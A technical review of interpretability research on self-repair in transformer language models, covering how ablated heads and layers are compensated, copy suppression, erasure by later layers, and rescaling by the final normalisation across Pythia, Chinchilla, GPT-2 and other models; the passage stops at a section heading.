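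A head does almost nothing on most tokens, and those cases dominate an average over all tokens. On the 2% of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of all the models. The filter makes sense, but it limits the result to those tokens. They note that other components are probably predicting the same token in these cases, which might make the loss of a head's contribution easier to repair than usual.

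On average the repair was incomplete. Rushing and Nanda show how much it varied between tokens for four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M, each on 5,000 tokens. Two of the heads were clearly repaired on average, but individual tokens varied widely around that average. For the other two, the change in the logit had no clear relation to the head's direct effect. One of these heads often had a large direct effect, so later components may have been restoring nearly all of its contribution. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, and the ablated model gave the correct next token a higher logit than the intact model.

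Contrary to Rushing and Nanda's expectation, smaller ablations did not give cleaner results than whole-layer ones. Their results are widely scattered, whereas those at layer 23 of Chinchilla 7B fall close to a line. This may be because The Pile is much more varied than the factual prompts, or because ablating all the heads in a layer together averages out irregular responses to ablating individual heads.

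Self-repair may also not occur for every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that it seems absent for heads that attend to the previous token and for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

### Copy suppression

Gupta and colleagues studied a narrower task but accounted for the repair more completely. They used the sentences about Mary and John from the earlier work on GPT-2 small, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. They call the heads that find and promote the right name "retrieval heads". They identified these heads by where they attend, ranked them by direct effect, and set the outputs of the highest-ranked to zero at every position in the prompt.

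Some of the repair came from copy suppression, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023 in a single head of GPT-2 small. If earlier layers have written a prediction of "Mary" into the residual stream, a copy-suppression head reads it, attends back to "Mary" in the text, and lowers the logit of "Mary". The head depends on the prediction to find its target. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the retrieval heads' signal in its input with a baseline, the head attended about equally to both names. Ablating the retrieval heads therefore weakens the suppression too, so the correct name's logit falls less than it otherwise would.

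Gupta and colleagues identified copy-suppression heads from the model's weights, without running any prompts. Using a random sample of 2,048 vocabulary tokens, they tested whether each head attends strongly to earlier copies of a token when the residual stream predicts that token, and whether a token the head attends to is among those whose logits it lowers most. A head scores highly only if it does well on both tests.

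Sorting the heads this way let them fill in the terms of their equation for the loss. When they zeroed ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. The release of copy suppression ($R$) accounted for 0.32 of this, and the backup response of all other heads and MLP layers ($B$) accounted for 0.51. The remaining 0.14 came from the normalisation ($N$).

Release can't exceed the amount of suppression in the intact model. In GPT-2 XL, this was only 0.41 logits, about 9% of the logit difference between the two names, and removing ten heads released more than three quarters of it. The backup response isn't limited in this way, and with twenty or more heads ablated, it was at least twice as large as release. When enough heads were removed, their combined contributions exceeded the whole logit difference, but the model still gave the correct name the higher logit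 on average.

### Less repair in larger Pythia models

To compare sizes, Gupta and colleagues used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. These models suit the comparison because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. The ten strongest retrieval heads contribute different amounts in different models, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers estimated what happens in each model when the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits.

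By this estimate, Pythia-410M, the smallest model, restored about 0.55 logits, while Pythia-12B, the largest, was left with a loss of about 0.38. Much of this difference came from copy suppression, which lowered the right name's advantage by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model. Even if suppression in the 12B model had disappeared, it could not have made up for half of the loss.

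A second experiment used 2,000 new prompts and removed contributions of about 0.8 logits. Its results, in logits, show where the repair came from in each model:

| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Release of copy suppression | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Final normalisation | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 128% |
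| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 32% |

The share of the loss that was restored drops sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The three smaller models restored everything they had lost, and the three larger ones restored less than half. The mechanism also differed among the smaller models. Release accounted for most of the restoration at 410M and none at 1B or 1.4B, where other attention heads made up for almost the entire loss.

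The study covers only six models, with one training run per size. Gupta and colleagues' confidence intervals measure variation between prompts, not between models trained from different starting points. This matters most at 1B, where one head supplied 90% of the positive response from attention. A second 1B model without such a head might have looked much more like the larger ones.

The division between release and backup is also less certain in the large models. Gupta and colleagues counted two copy-suppression heads at every size, while the number of retrieval heads they identified rose from 98 at 410M to 389 at 12B. If suppression is also spread over more heads in larger models, the analysis would miss some of it and count its release as backup. This would barely affect the total share restored, which depends only on the removed contribution and the loss at the output.

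Large models can still compensate for ablation. Gupta and colleagues fixed the heads that responded most to the ablation at their outputs from the intact model. In Pythia-12B, this increased the loss by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the attention heads had been only 0.07. When they also fixed the copy-suppression heads, the loss in each of the three largest models exceeded the contribution removed by the ablation, so the remaining changes in the network must have made the loss worse. Larger models seem to respond to the damage in both helpful and harmful ways that partly cancel, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested whether this explains the trend with size.

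Another proposed explanation for the decline in release is that smaller models might overshoot their final preference for the right name and rely on copy suppression to correct the excess. They would then have more suppression to release after an ablation. If you apply the unembedding after each layer of the four smaller models, the preference rises above its final value and then falls back. In the two largest models, it is highest at the end.

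This fits the 410M model but not the 1B and 1.4B models, which also overshoot but released almost nothing in the second experiment. The overshoot also depends on how the score is defined. It disappears from the average when the right name's logit is compared with the mean logit of the rest of the vocabulary instead of with the other name's logit.

### OPT, Llama and compressed heads

Gupta and colleagues repeated parts of this work in OPT, another open model family, using models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. For a loss of 0.5 logits, release again decreased with size, and in the largest model the copy-suppression heads pushed slightly harder against the right name after the ablation. This comparison covers only release, however. When the researchers ablated progressively more retrieval heads, both the smallest and the largest OPT models kept restoring a substantial part of the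 loss. The OPT ablations therefore support the decline in release more clearly than a decline in repair as a whole.

Llama 3.1 8B also showed repair when its retrieval heads were ablated. This extends the finding to a newer model but provides no evidence about size, because the study tested only one Llama model and did not match the amount of damage to that in the other families.

In another replication, Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads without removing them. They quantized the heads' weights to 4 bits, which stores them at lower precision. They aimed for a loss of about 0.5 logits in the heads' direct contribution, but two of the Pythia models never reached this. In Pythia, the fraction of the loss that reached the output rose from 0.55 at 410M to 0.91 at 12B, with some variation in between. In OPT, it rose from 0.41 in the smallest model to 0.98 in the largest.

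The trend with size therefore also appears with damage other than setting heads to zero, but the amount of repair depends heavily on the kind of damage. Pythia-410M restored all of a 0.5-logit loss after ablation but less than half of a similar loss after quantization, a difference that a single "repair rate" for each model would hide.

Gupta and colleagues zeroed half of the attention heads in models of different sizes. When that half included many of the top retrieval heads, repair decreased with model size but remained positive. Repair stayed around zero, with no clear trend, when they chose the heads at random. Removing so many heads also removes some that would have compensated.

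Ahmad and colleagues tested three further families, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, as well as Llama, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two MLP neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of its ability to tell true statements from false ones. When they weakened the signal in these neurons, later units that had opposed the correct verdict opposed it less. They found the same response in the base versions of the models, so it did not come from the instruction tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. They measured individual units, so their results do not show how much of the loss the whole network restored.

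### Chinchilla 70B

The largest model with related evidence is Chinchilla 70B, which is from the same family as the original model and ten times its size. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letters A to D. They found 45 attention heads and MLP layers that together supplied 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. They then replaced each one's output with its output on a question with a different correct answer, and compared the total effect with the direct effect.

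The two measures agreed only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, which is what self-repair would produce. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later parts of the model might weaken logits that are too strong, but also mentioned possible side effects of mixing activations from two prompts and of holding the final normalisation constant. They did not compare every component's direct effect before and after an ablation, so their data cannot show whether anything downstream compensated.

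At least one head had the opposite pattern, with a total effect far larger than its direct effect. It supplied information that later heads needed to find the correct letter, so replacing its output also disrupted those heads.

The experiment could not have been used to compare the two Chinchilla models, because Chinchilla 7B did about as well as guessing. Given five worked examples, it chose the correct letter 26% of the time, compared with 68% for Chinchilla 70B.

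### Has anyone repeated the whole-layer experiment?

No one appears to have repeated McGrath and colleagues' full measurement in another language model. A few later studies removed or skipped whole layers, but they measured something else or used a different kind of network.

*Accordion* (2026) tested a model that runs some of its layers a second time. Removing the second pass from three adjacent layers together did only 15–33% as much damage as the three individual removals added up. For layers that were further apart, the figure was 96–103%. The paper refers to the Hydra effect but does not claim to have found a compensation mechanism. Simple backup would produce the opposite result, because if one layer can stand in for another, removing either one alone does little damage and removing both does more than the sum. The result for adjacent layers suggests that they depend on each other,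 so that removing one already disrupts the next.

Outside language models, *Is One Layer Enough?* describes self-repair in models that make predictions from tables. When the experimenters skipped a layer, performance dropped at that point but often recovered in later layers. They measured overall performance and did not calculate each layer's direct effect.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation in an image model. As a control, it compares ablating a block with making a change of the same size, at the same place, that is unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not just the size of the disturbance. A similar control in a language model would help show whether later layers respond to the loss of a particular signal or to any large change in the residual stream.

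In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers of intact models partly cancel each other's output in five of seven families. They did not find this in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so the cancellation and self-repair cannot be the same phenomenon.

The main studies of language models differ in almost every part of their design:

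| Study | Component ablated | Text | Replacement | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three attention heads together | Sentences with two names | Average output over similar sentences with other names | GPT-2 small |
| McGrath and colleagues | One whole attention or MLP layer, at the last position | Facts with the object missing | Outputs on 15 other prompts | Chinchilla 7B |
| Lieberum and colleagues | One attention head or MLP layer | Multiple-choice questions | Output on a question with another correct letter | Chinchilla 70B |
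| Rushing and Nanda | One attention head | Ordinary text from The Pile | Output on unrelated text | Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B; GPT-2 small and medium; Llama-7B |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One or two MLP neurons | True and false statements | Value shifted towards that for the opposite statement | Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B |
| Gupta and colleagues | Groups of attention heads, at all positions | Sentences with two names | Zero | GPT-2 XL; Pythia 410M to 12B; OPT 125M to 6.7B; Llama 3.1 8B |

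These differences make it risky to compare percentages between studies. For example, Pythia-6.9B restored 32% of a loss, while the middle layers of the similarly sized Chinchilla 7B restored about 70%. This doesn't show that Chinchilla is better at repairing itself, because the Pythia figure is for selected heads on one artificial task and the Chinchilla figure is for whole layers on factual prompts. Gupta and colleagues also set the heads to zero throughout the prompt, which may have damaged information that other heads needed to compensate, at earlier positions that the Chinchilla study left intact.

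The studies also score the prediction differently. McGrath and colleagues track a single token's centred logit, while Gupta and colleagues subtract one name's logit from the other's. If the later layers responded to an ablation by raising the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 0.5 each, the first measure would show almost all of that increase as repair and the second would show none.

For the same reasons, the decline with size in Pythia may not apply to whole layers. A 70-billion-parameter model might restore less than 70% after losing an attention layer, or it might restore more. Someone could test the effect of size by ablating whole layers in all six Pythia models on the factual prompts, since the models and prompts are openly available.

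## What do late layers erase, and how is erasure shown?

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in Chinchilla 7B, late MLP layers lowered the leading token's logit less than before. They called this lowering "erasure", but a layer that lowers a logit could be doing several different things:

- It may simply have a negative direct effect on the leading token, for whatever reason.
- It may erase, which means reading what a particular earlier component wrote and writing part of it back with the opposite sign.
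- It may lower confidence in general, for instance by pushing every prediction towards common words.

One run of the intact network can establish a negative direct effect. Erasure requires more evidence because it is a claim about what the later layer would do if the earlier layer's output were missing.

Suppose an early component P adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball" and a later component N subtracts 1.4. N might be reading P's output. Alternatively, P and N might both be reading a third component, G, which has written that the prompt is about sport. These invented numbers show what happens in each case:

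| | P's contribution | N's contribution | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| P ablated, if N reads P | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| P ablated, if N reads G | 0.0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Only an intervention on P's output can show whether N responds to P or G drives both. Running more prompts through the intact network doesn't help, because P and N would rise and fall together in both cases. Ablating G doesn't help either, because it would silence both components. Rushing and Nanda's definition of erasure excludes cases where a shared cause drives both components.

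The Chinchilla experiment passes this test for whole layers, since the MLP layers' opposition weakened when an attention layer was ablated. But the ablation also changed the layers in between, so the MLP layers may have been responding to one of those instead. They may also oppose any signal for "baseball", whichever component wrote it.

### Erasing heads in GELU-4L

The most direct demonstration of erasure comes from GELU-4L, a small model with four layers (0 to 3) and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. A model has far more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components free up space by erasing what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, looked for such components.

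To measure how much of a component's output is still present later on, they defined the projection ratio

$$PR(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is the component's output and $\mathbf{a}$ is the residual stream at some later point. The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing is left in its direction. For example, if a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is then (2, 3), the ratio is 4/4 = 1. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), the stream becomes (0.2, 4) and the ratio drops to 0.4/4 = 0.1. The same formula applied to the later head's own output gives −3.6/4 = −0.9, so that head has removed 90% of what the first one wrote.

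On 300 samples of the model's training text, the attention heads in layer 2 removed most of what one head in layer 0 had written. The projection ratio of that head's output was about 1 right after the head wrote it and stayed close to 1 through layer 1, but fell to 0.12 after the layer 2 heads had run. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction. Their combined output had a median ratio of −0.907, with the middle half of cases between −1.128 and −0.700. A ratio below −1 means that they removed more than the layer 0 head wrote.

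These measurements come from the intact network, so a shared cause could still explain them. Janiak and colleagues therefore subtracted the layer-0 head's output from the input that determines what information the six later heads copy. Everything else still received the output, and the six heads attended to the same positions as before. The ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the median ratios of the individual heads went to about zero. They estimate that around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this direct connection.

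This test is more precise than the one in Chinchilla 7B because it identifies the route as well as the dependence, but it covers only one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues also include a middle step in their definition of erasure, in which other components use the information before it is removed. Their experiments test the writing and the removal but not this use, so they don't establish that the purpose of erasure is to free up space.

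### Credit for a contribution that later heads remove

Direct logit attribution uses a component's output to calculate its direct effect on the logits. It skips all later layers, so it counts the component's full contribution even if later components remove it.

To see how much this matters in GELU-4L, Janiak and colleagues measured contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens, at every position in 30 texts. They compared the layer-0 head's contribution with the part of the six erasing heads' contribution that depended on that head. The two were strongly anti-correlated (r = −0.70), with a slope of −0.61, meaning that the erasing heads removed about 0.61 logits for each additional logit the layer-0 head appeared to contribute. If nothing else responded, ablating the layer-0 head would therefore look like 61% self-repair, even with no backup response.

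They then constructed prompts on which the attribution is clearly misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top", and direct logit attribution attributes part of this difference to the layer-0 head. When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its direct effect hardly changed, so the head raises "bottom" relative to "top" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. They found the same for "State" after "I went to university at Michigan", and for two other prompts. When they replaced the inputs of the heads with the largest direct effects on each prompt, those heads' contributions changed drastically.

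They chose these prompts because the head's output happens to align with the predicted tokens, so the examples show that direct logit attribution can mislead, but not how often it does. The replacement test alone isn't evidence of erasure, because a head that always favours "bottom" by the same amount would pass it even if no later head removed anything and its push reached the output. The case against the head needs both findings, that its push doesn't depend on the prompt and that later heads remove most of it.

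### A few neurons, different ones on different prompts

In larger models, the most detailed evidence of erasure comes from single MLP neurons. Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of cases in which that MLP layer compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct token rose most. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one afterwards, as we would expect from erasure.

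However, the final MLP layer as a whole almost always raised the correct token's logit on these tokens, often by a lot. A layer can therefore have a positive direct effect and still contain neurons that erase. A layer can also lower the logit without erasing, so the sign of a whole layer's contribution is a poor guide to erasure.

A small number of neurons can account for much of the compensation. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but on more than 40% of the tokens where the ablated head had its largest direct effect, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of that effect. The top neurons vary from token to token. Rushing and Nanda identified the ten neurons in Pythia-160M that compensated most on each token, and no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. They suggest a link with "suppression neurons", which other researchers found to lower the probabilities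 of groups of related tokens. If each neuron suppresses its own group, different predictions would involve different neurons.

These figures probably make the erasure look more concentrated than it is. The largest of 11,008 changes, picked after the fact, will be fairly large even if most of the changes are noise. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons hardly change, while the other 40% change by small amounts that partly cancel but are not negligible together. Because of this cancellation, the top neurons' shares can add up to more than the whole layer's compensation.

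In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the neurons with the strongest compensation typically had negative direct effects in the intact model. In Llama-7B, this was true only of the top-ranked neuron. Lower-ranked neurons typically did not oppose the correct token before ablation, so their response looks more like backup than release of erasure.

### Lowering confidence in general

A late layer can also lower the probability of the correct answer without responding to any particular earlier component. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) ran GPT-2 small on prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" and applied the unembedding after each layer. The probability of the correct capital rose in the late layers but dropped sharply at the end. They found a similar drop in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B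 and Llama-2 7B, and tested two possible causes in the final layer.

Most attention heads in GPT-2 small's final layer attend to the first token of the prompt, and some copy a vector from it that promotes common tokens such as "the", "and" and the full stop. When Lv and colleagues masked attention so that these heads could attend only to the last position, the capital's probability after the attention layer rose from 13.41% to 31.68%.

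For the final MLP layer, they approximated its output by a linear regression:

$$\tilde{m} = b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r\, r$$

$a_h$ is the output of attention head $h$ in the same layer, $r$ is the residual stream entering the layer, and $b$ is a vector that is the same for every prompt. In GPT-2 small, $b$ points in nearly the same direction as the average unembedding vector, weighted by token frequency (cosine similarity 0.933), so adding it pushes any prediction towards common tokens. Subtracting $b$ from the residual stream raised the capital's final probability from 15.51% to 25.93%. Elsewhere the paper gives the starting probability as 5.53%, probably because the 15.51% figure already includes the effect of the attention mask.

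Lv and colleagues call this an anti-overconfidence mechanism. A model incurs a large loss in training when it is confident and wrong, so moving its predictions towards common tokens limits that loss. This is plausible, but their experiments raise the probability of capitals known to be correct, where more confidence can only help. To show that the mechanism limits loss, they would have to remove it on text where the model's top prediction is often wrong and find that the loss goes up. They describe their hypothesis about the final MLP layer as anecdotal, because they could test it only in GPT-2 models.

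The push along $b$ isn't erasure, because it is the same whatever the earlier layers wrote. The regression does include a term for the incoming residual stream. If the MLP layer removed a fixed fraction of everything it received, the coefficient $w_r$ would be clearly negative, but its value in GPT-2 small's final layer is 0.01. (A single coefficient for the whole stream could miss the removal of one signal within it.)

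A constant push also can't explain the Chinchilla 7B result, because it would remain after an attention layer was ablated, whereas the MLP layers' opposition weakened. But a layer could also reduce confidence by an amount that depends on the prediction. If it lowers the leading token more the further ahead that token is, then ablating an attention layer that promotes the token will also weaken the opposition. Such a layer erases by the causal definition, even though it responds to the size of the lead and not to any particular component.

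### Correct answers and leading tokens

Lv and colleagues tracked the correct answer, which is often not the leading token. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 small tends to continue "The capital of France is" with a safe word like "not". In such cases, the final layer can lower the correct answer's score while raising the leading token's score.

Something similar may explain the results of Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), who asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters mostly did little better than guessing among 1, 2 and 3. Yet a simple classifier could read the correct count from their intermediate layers with over 80% accuracy. Datta and colleagues conclude that late layers suppress the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute suppression of about 4%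 of probability mass to the second-to-last MLP layer, 9% to the final layer's attention heads and 8% to its MLP layer. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, they attribute almost all of the suppression, about 7.5%, to the final MLP layer.

They measured suppression only on prompts that the model got wrong, as the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. This gap widens when a layer lowers the probability of the correct count, but also when it raises that of the wrong one. Since the model gives the wrong answer on all these prompts, some layer must raise its probability relative to the correct one. The wrong answer is also the leading token, so the late MLP layers are increasing the leading token's advantage over the correct answer, which is close to the opposite of what McGrath and colleagues saw.

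Datta and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts and found a late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B whose output made the correct count less likely. The swap shows that this head influences the answer, but not whether it removes another component's output or, if it does, which component's.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) found that late MLP layers promoted a word the model had been told to avoid. The prompts asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a one-word answer and forbade the obvious one, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. On prompts where the model would otherwise have given the forbidden word with a probability of at least 80%, the final MLP layer added 12.4 to that word's logit when the model said it and 9.7 when the model complied. The final attention layer lowered the logit by 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

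When the model broke the rule, the forbidden word was its leading token, so the final MLP layer did not lower the leading token's raw logit on these prompts. But the formula doesn't centre the logits, so some of the 12.4 may be an increase shared by the whole vocabulary. When the model complied, the forbidden word's probability fell over the last few layers, so the logits of competing tokens must have risen more than its own. A positive raw contribution therefore doesn't show that the MLP layer raised the word's logit more than those of competing tokens.

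Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, swapped activations between prompts that asked Qwen3-4B to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Two late MLP layers, 31 and 35, were among the four components with the largest effect on the choice. Layers with that much influence are probably not just counteracting what attention has already decided. But the ranking is by total influence, so some neurons in these layers might still erase, as some do in Pythia-160M even though the layer as a whole helps the prediction.

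Late MLP layers evidently don't oppose the leading token on every task. The studies differ too much in which token they track and how they score it to establish how common the opposition is.

### Do arbitrary tokens receive the same opposition?

Even a large negative contribution may mean very little. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logit of the predicted token into contributions from individual MLP neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's output). Across 18 models, the negative contributions added up to a median of seven times the net total. In a model he trained with the GPT-2 small design, they added up to twenty times the net, so a net of 10 logits would be the sum of +210 and −200.

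This large apparent opposition to the prediction can arise without any component opposing it. A component's output almost always overlaps somewhat with a token's unembedding vector, even if the component has nothing to do with that token, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. If 40,000 components each contribute 0.01 logits with a random sign, the positive and negative contributions will each add up to about 200 logits, while the net is typically only around 2.

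Oskin tested whether models have components that suppress a rival token by comparing pairs of positions in a text. The last four tokens were the same at both positions, but the model confidently predicted different tokens because the earlier context differed. The token that wins at one position is a serious candidate at the other, so any such components should be active there. He found none, and the negative contributions to the losing token were no different from those to any other token. In at least 95% of pairs, the net contribution to the losing token was still positive, and it lost because the winning token received more, by a median of three to five logits. Removing eight of the components that lowered the losing token made it win in only 8–26% of pairs, and Oskin notes that the same would happen with any token.

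A neuron with a negative direct effect on a token therefore doesn't necessarily erase it. This applies less directly to Chinchilla 7B, because Oskin's control concerns losing tokens, while McGrath and colleagues followed the leading one. They also measured whole layers, in which most of the random contributions have already cancelled. Because they centred each layer's contributions to average zero over the vocabulary, an MLP layer that lowers the leading token on prompt after prompt is unlikely to do so by chance. On a single prompt it could easily be chance, because a layer's contribution to an individual token can be well above or below the average.

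The reduction in erasure after ablation is better evidence than the negative sign of the later MLP layers' contributions. Ablating an attention layer changes the input to later MLP layers, so contributions unrelated to the prediction would also change, but they should rise about as often as they fall. When layer 23 of Chinchilla 7B was ablated, the later layers' response instead closely followed the ablated layer's direct effect, and most of that response came from MLP layers.

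It is still unclear whether the MLP layers single out the leading token. Oskin found that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the residual stream is a fixed linear function of what it receives, whatever the model is about to predict. If that function subtracts part of its input, the layer will erase part of every signal it receives, including the one for the leading token. This would fit Patrawala and colleagues' finding that adjacent layers partly cancel each other.

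Oskin also wrote new associations into his model and measured how much of their direction survived to the end. About a tenth survived when he wrote them before the second layer, and up to eight tenths when he wrote them in the last third of the network. Some of this loss may be dilution by what other layers add, rather than removal. One could test whether late layers specifically remove the prediction by adding an arbitrary signal at the same layer and of the same size as the leading token's signal, then comparing how much of each the later layers remove.

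## Could the way of measuring produce the effect?

After an ablation, part of a lost logit can come back without any later layer changing its output. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, and removing a component's output usually makes the stream smaller. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling contributes a noticeable part of self-repair, though they had expected attention and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it.

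### Rescaling by the final normalisation

The stream shrinks when the removed output points in roughly the same direction as the stream itself. If the stream has length 10 and the output has length 0.2 in the same direction, 9.8 remains. If the output is at a right angle to the stream, removing it hardly changes the length. Rushing and Nanda suggest that alignment is common because when a head strongly promotes a token, other components are probably promoting it too. A replacement from another prompt is unlikely to point the same way, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

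The simplest case is a last-layer head in a model such as Pythia, where only the final normalisation can respond. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the normalisation factor $\sigma$ before and after the ablation, and let $\Delta DE$ be the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with $S$. The change in the logit is then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE.$$

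The first term enlarges the original logit, and the second rescales the head's lost contribution. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the head's direct effect, although no component has responded to the ablation.

Subtracting $\Delta DE$ from both sides shows why such a small ratio matters:

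$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)(\text{logit} + \Delta DE).$$

The repair is proportional to the logit that remains after the ablation, which is usually much larger than the part lost. Rushing and Nanda report that ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M can shrink the residual stream by around 5%. If that head supplied 5% of a logit of 10, the ablation would leave 9.5. Dividing by a scaling factor that is now 0.95 of its original size would give 9.5/0.95 = 10, so the repair would look perfect.

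Centring the logits doesn't remove this effect, because rescaling widens the gaps between the logits instead of shifting them all equally. The probability of the leading token does recover. But multiplying all the logits by the same factor cannot change their order, so if the ablation puts another token ahead of "baseball", rescaling alone cannot reverse that.

### Two estimates of its size

Rushing and Nanda estimated how much the rescaling restores in practice by subtracting the changes in all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair. They divided the remainder by the ablated head's direct effect, using the token filter and the caps at 0 and 100% mentioned earlier. In most of their models, the average was around 30% in many layers.

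They warn that this figure shows the effect exists but is not a precise measurement. Setting negative values to zero raises the average, while capping values at 100% lowers it. The average could also be 30% if rescaling restored the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the others. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If the network restored 60% of a head's direct effect and rescaling supplied half of that, rescaling would account for 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair.

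Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller figure, at most 4.5%, for the neurons they studied in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They measured the residual stream's size on 50 pairs of true and false statements per model, before and after they changed the neurons that carry the verdict. If rescaling were the whole explanation, it would multiply every later neuron's contribution by the ratio of the two sizes. They compared this prediction with the observed change for one strongly responding neuron in each model.

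The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen that contributed −2.86 to the correct verdict on true statements. Under the strongest intervention, its contribution rose by 6.94. The residual stream had grown, so the normalisation multiplied every contribution by 0.89. That alone would have raised the neuron's contribution by about 0.3, which is 4.5% of the rise. Within the range of natural activations, rescaling accounted for at most 0.6% of any change. In half of the comparisons, it would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change. Rescaling also cannot explain why some neurons' contributions to the verdict went from negative to positive, since multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

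The two estimates don't conflict, because they measure different things. Rushing and Nanda's figure is the growth in the whole remaining logit, as a share of one head's lost contribution. Ahmad and colleagues' figure is the rescaling of one neuron's contribution, as a share of the change in that neuron. In the example above, a ratio of 1.02 restored 38% of the loss. If a layer contributes −1.2 before an ablation and −0.5 after it, the same ratio would only change −1.2 to −1.224, which is slightly in the wrong direction.

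The interventions also differ, since ablation removes an output that usually aligns with the stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues inserted the value for the opposite statement, sometimes exaggerated, which can make the stream longer. They caution that their result does not apply to ablations that delete a component's output, where the rescaling is real and researchers have to control for it.

### Which normalisation factor did the 2023 study use?

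McGrath and colleagues fix $\sigma$ at the value it has "in the forward pass". But an ablated run is another forward pass with its own $\sigma$, and they don't specify which value they used for the direct effects after an ablation. They more likely reused the value from the clean run, because they write that layers the ablation cannot reach keep exactly the same direct effect, and a new $\sigma$ would rescale the direct effects of those layers too. However, they may have ignored the rescaling when they wrote that sentence.

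If they used the clean value, the compensatory effect includes only changes in the layers' outputs, and any help from the final normalisation is in addition to the 70%. If they used the new value, their figures for the later layers include some rescaling, which could have raised or lowered the 70%.

Even then, rescaling could not have produced the pattern they describe. It multiplies every contribution by the same factor, but attention layer 20's contribution rose substantially while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. A factor above one would also have made the MLP layers' opposition look stronger, but it became weaker. The observation that led to these findings is less secure, because the total effect always includes the real change in $\sigma$. Some of the cases in which the direct effect exceeded the total effect may have involved no response from any layer.

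Fixing the final $\sigma$ also does not control for the normalisation steps at the layers' inputs, which can change what those layers compute. *Conditional Co-Ablation* controlled for these in GPT-2 small by recording the intact model's factor at each normalisation step and reusing it after the name movers were ablated. The apparent backup heads became easier to find, with the AUC rising from 0.941 to 0.983, whereas they should have become harder to find if rescaling had created them. The AUC rose because rescaling had also been inflating the scores of other heads.

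The same problem affects methods that estimate importance from gradients, which measure how the output changes when a component changes slightly. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats $\sigma$ as a constant in this calculation, because otherwise the rescaling makes the component look less important than it is.

### The replacement value

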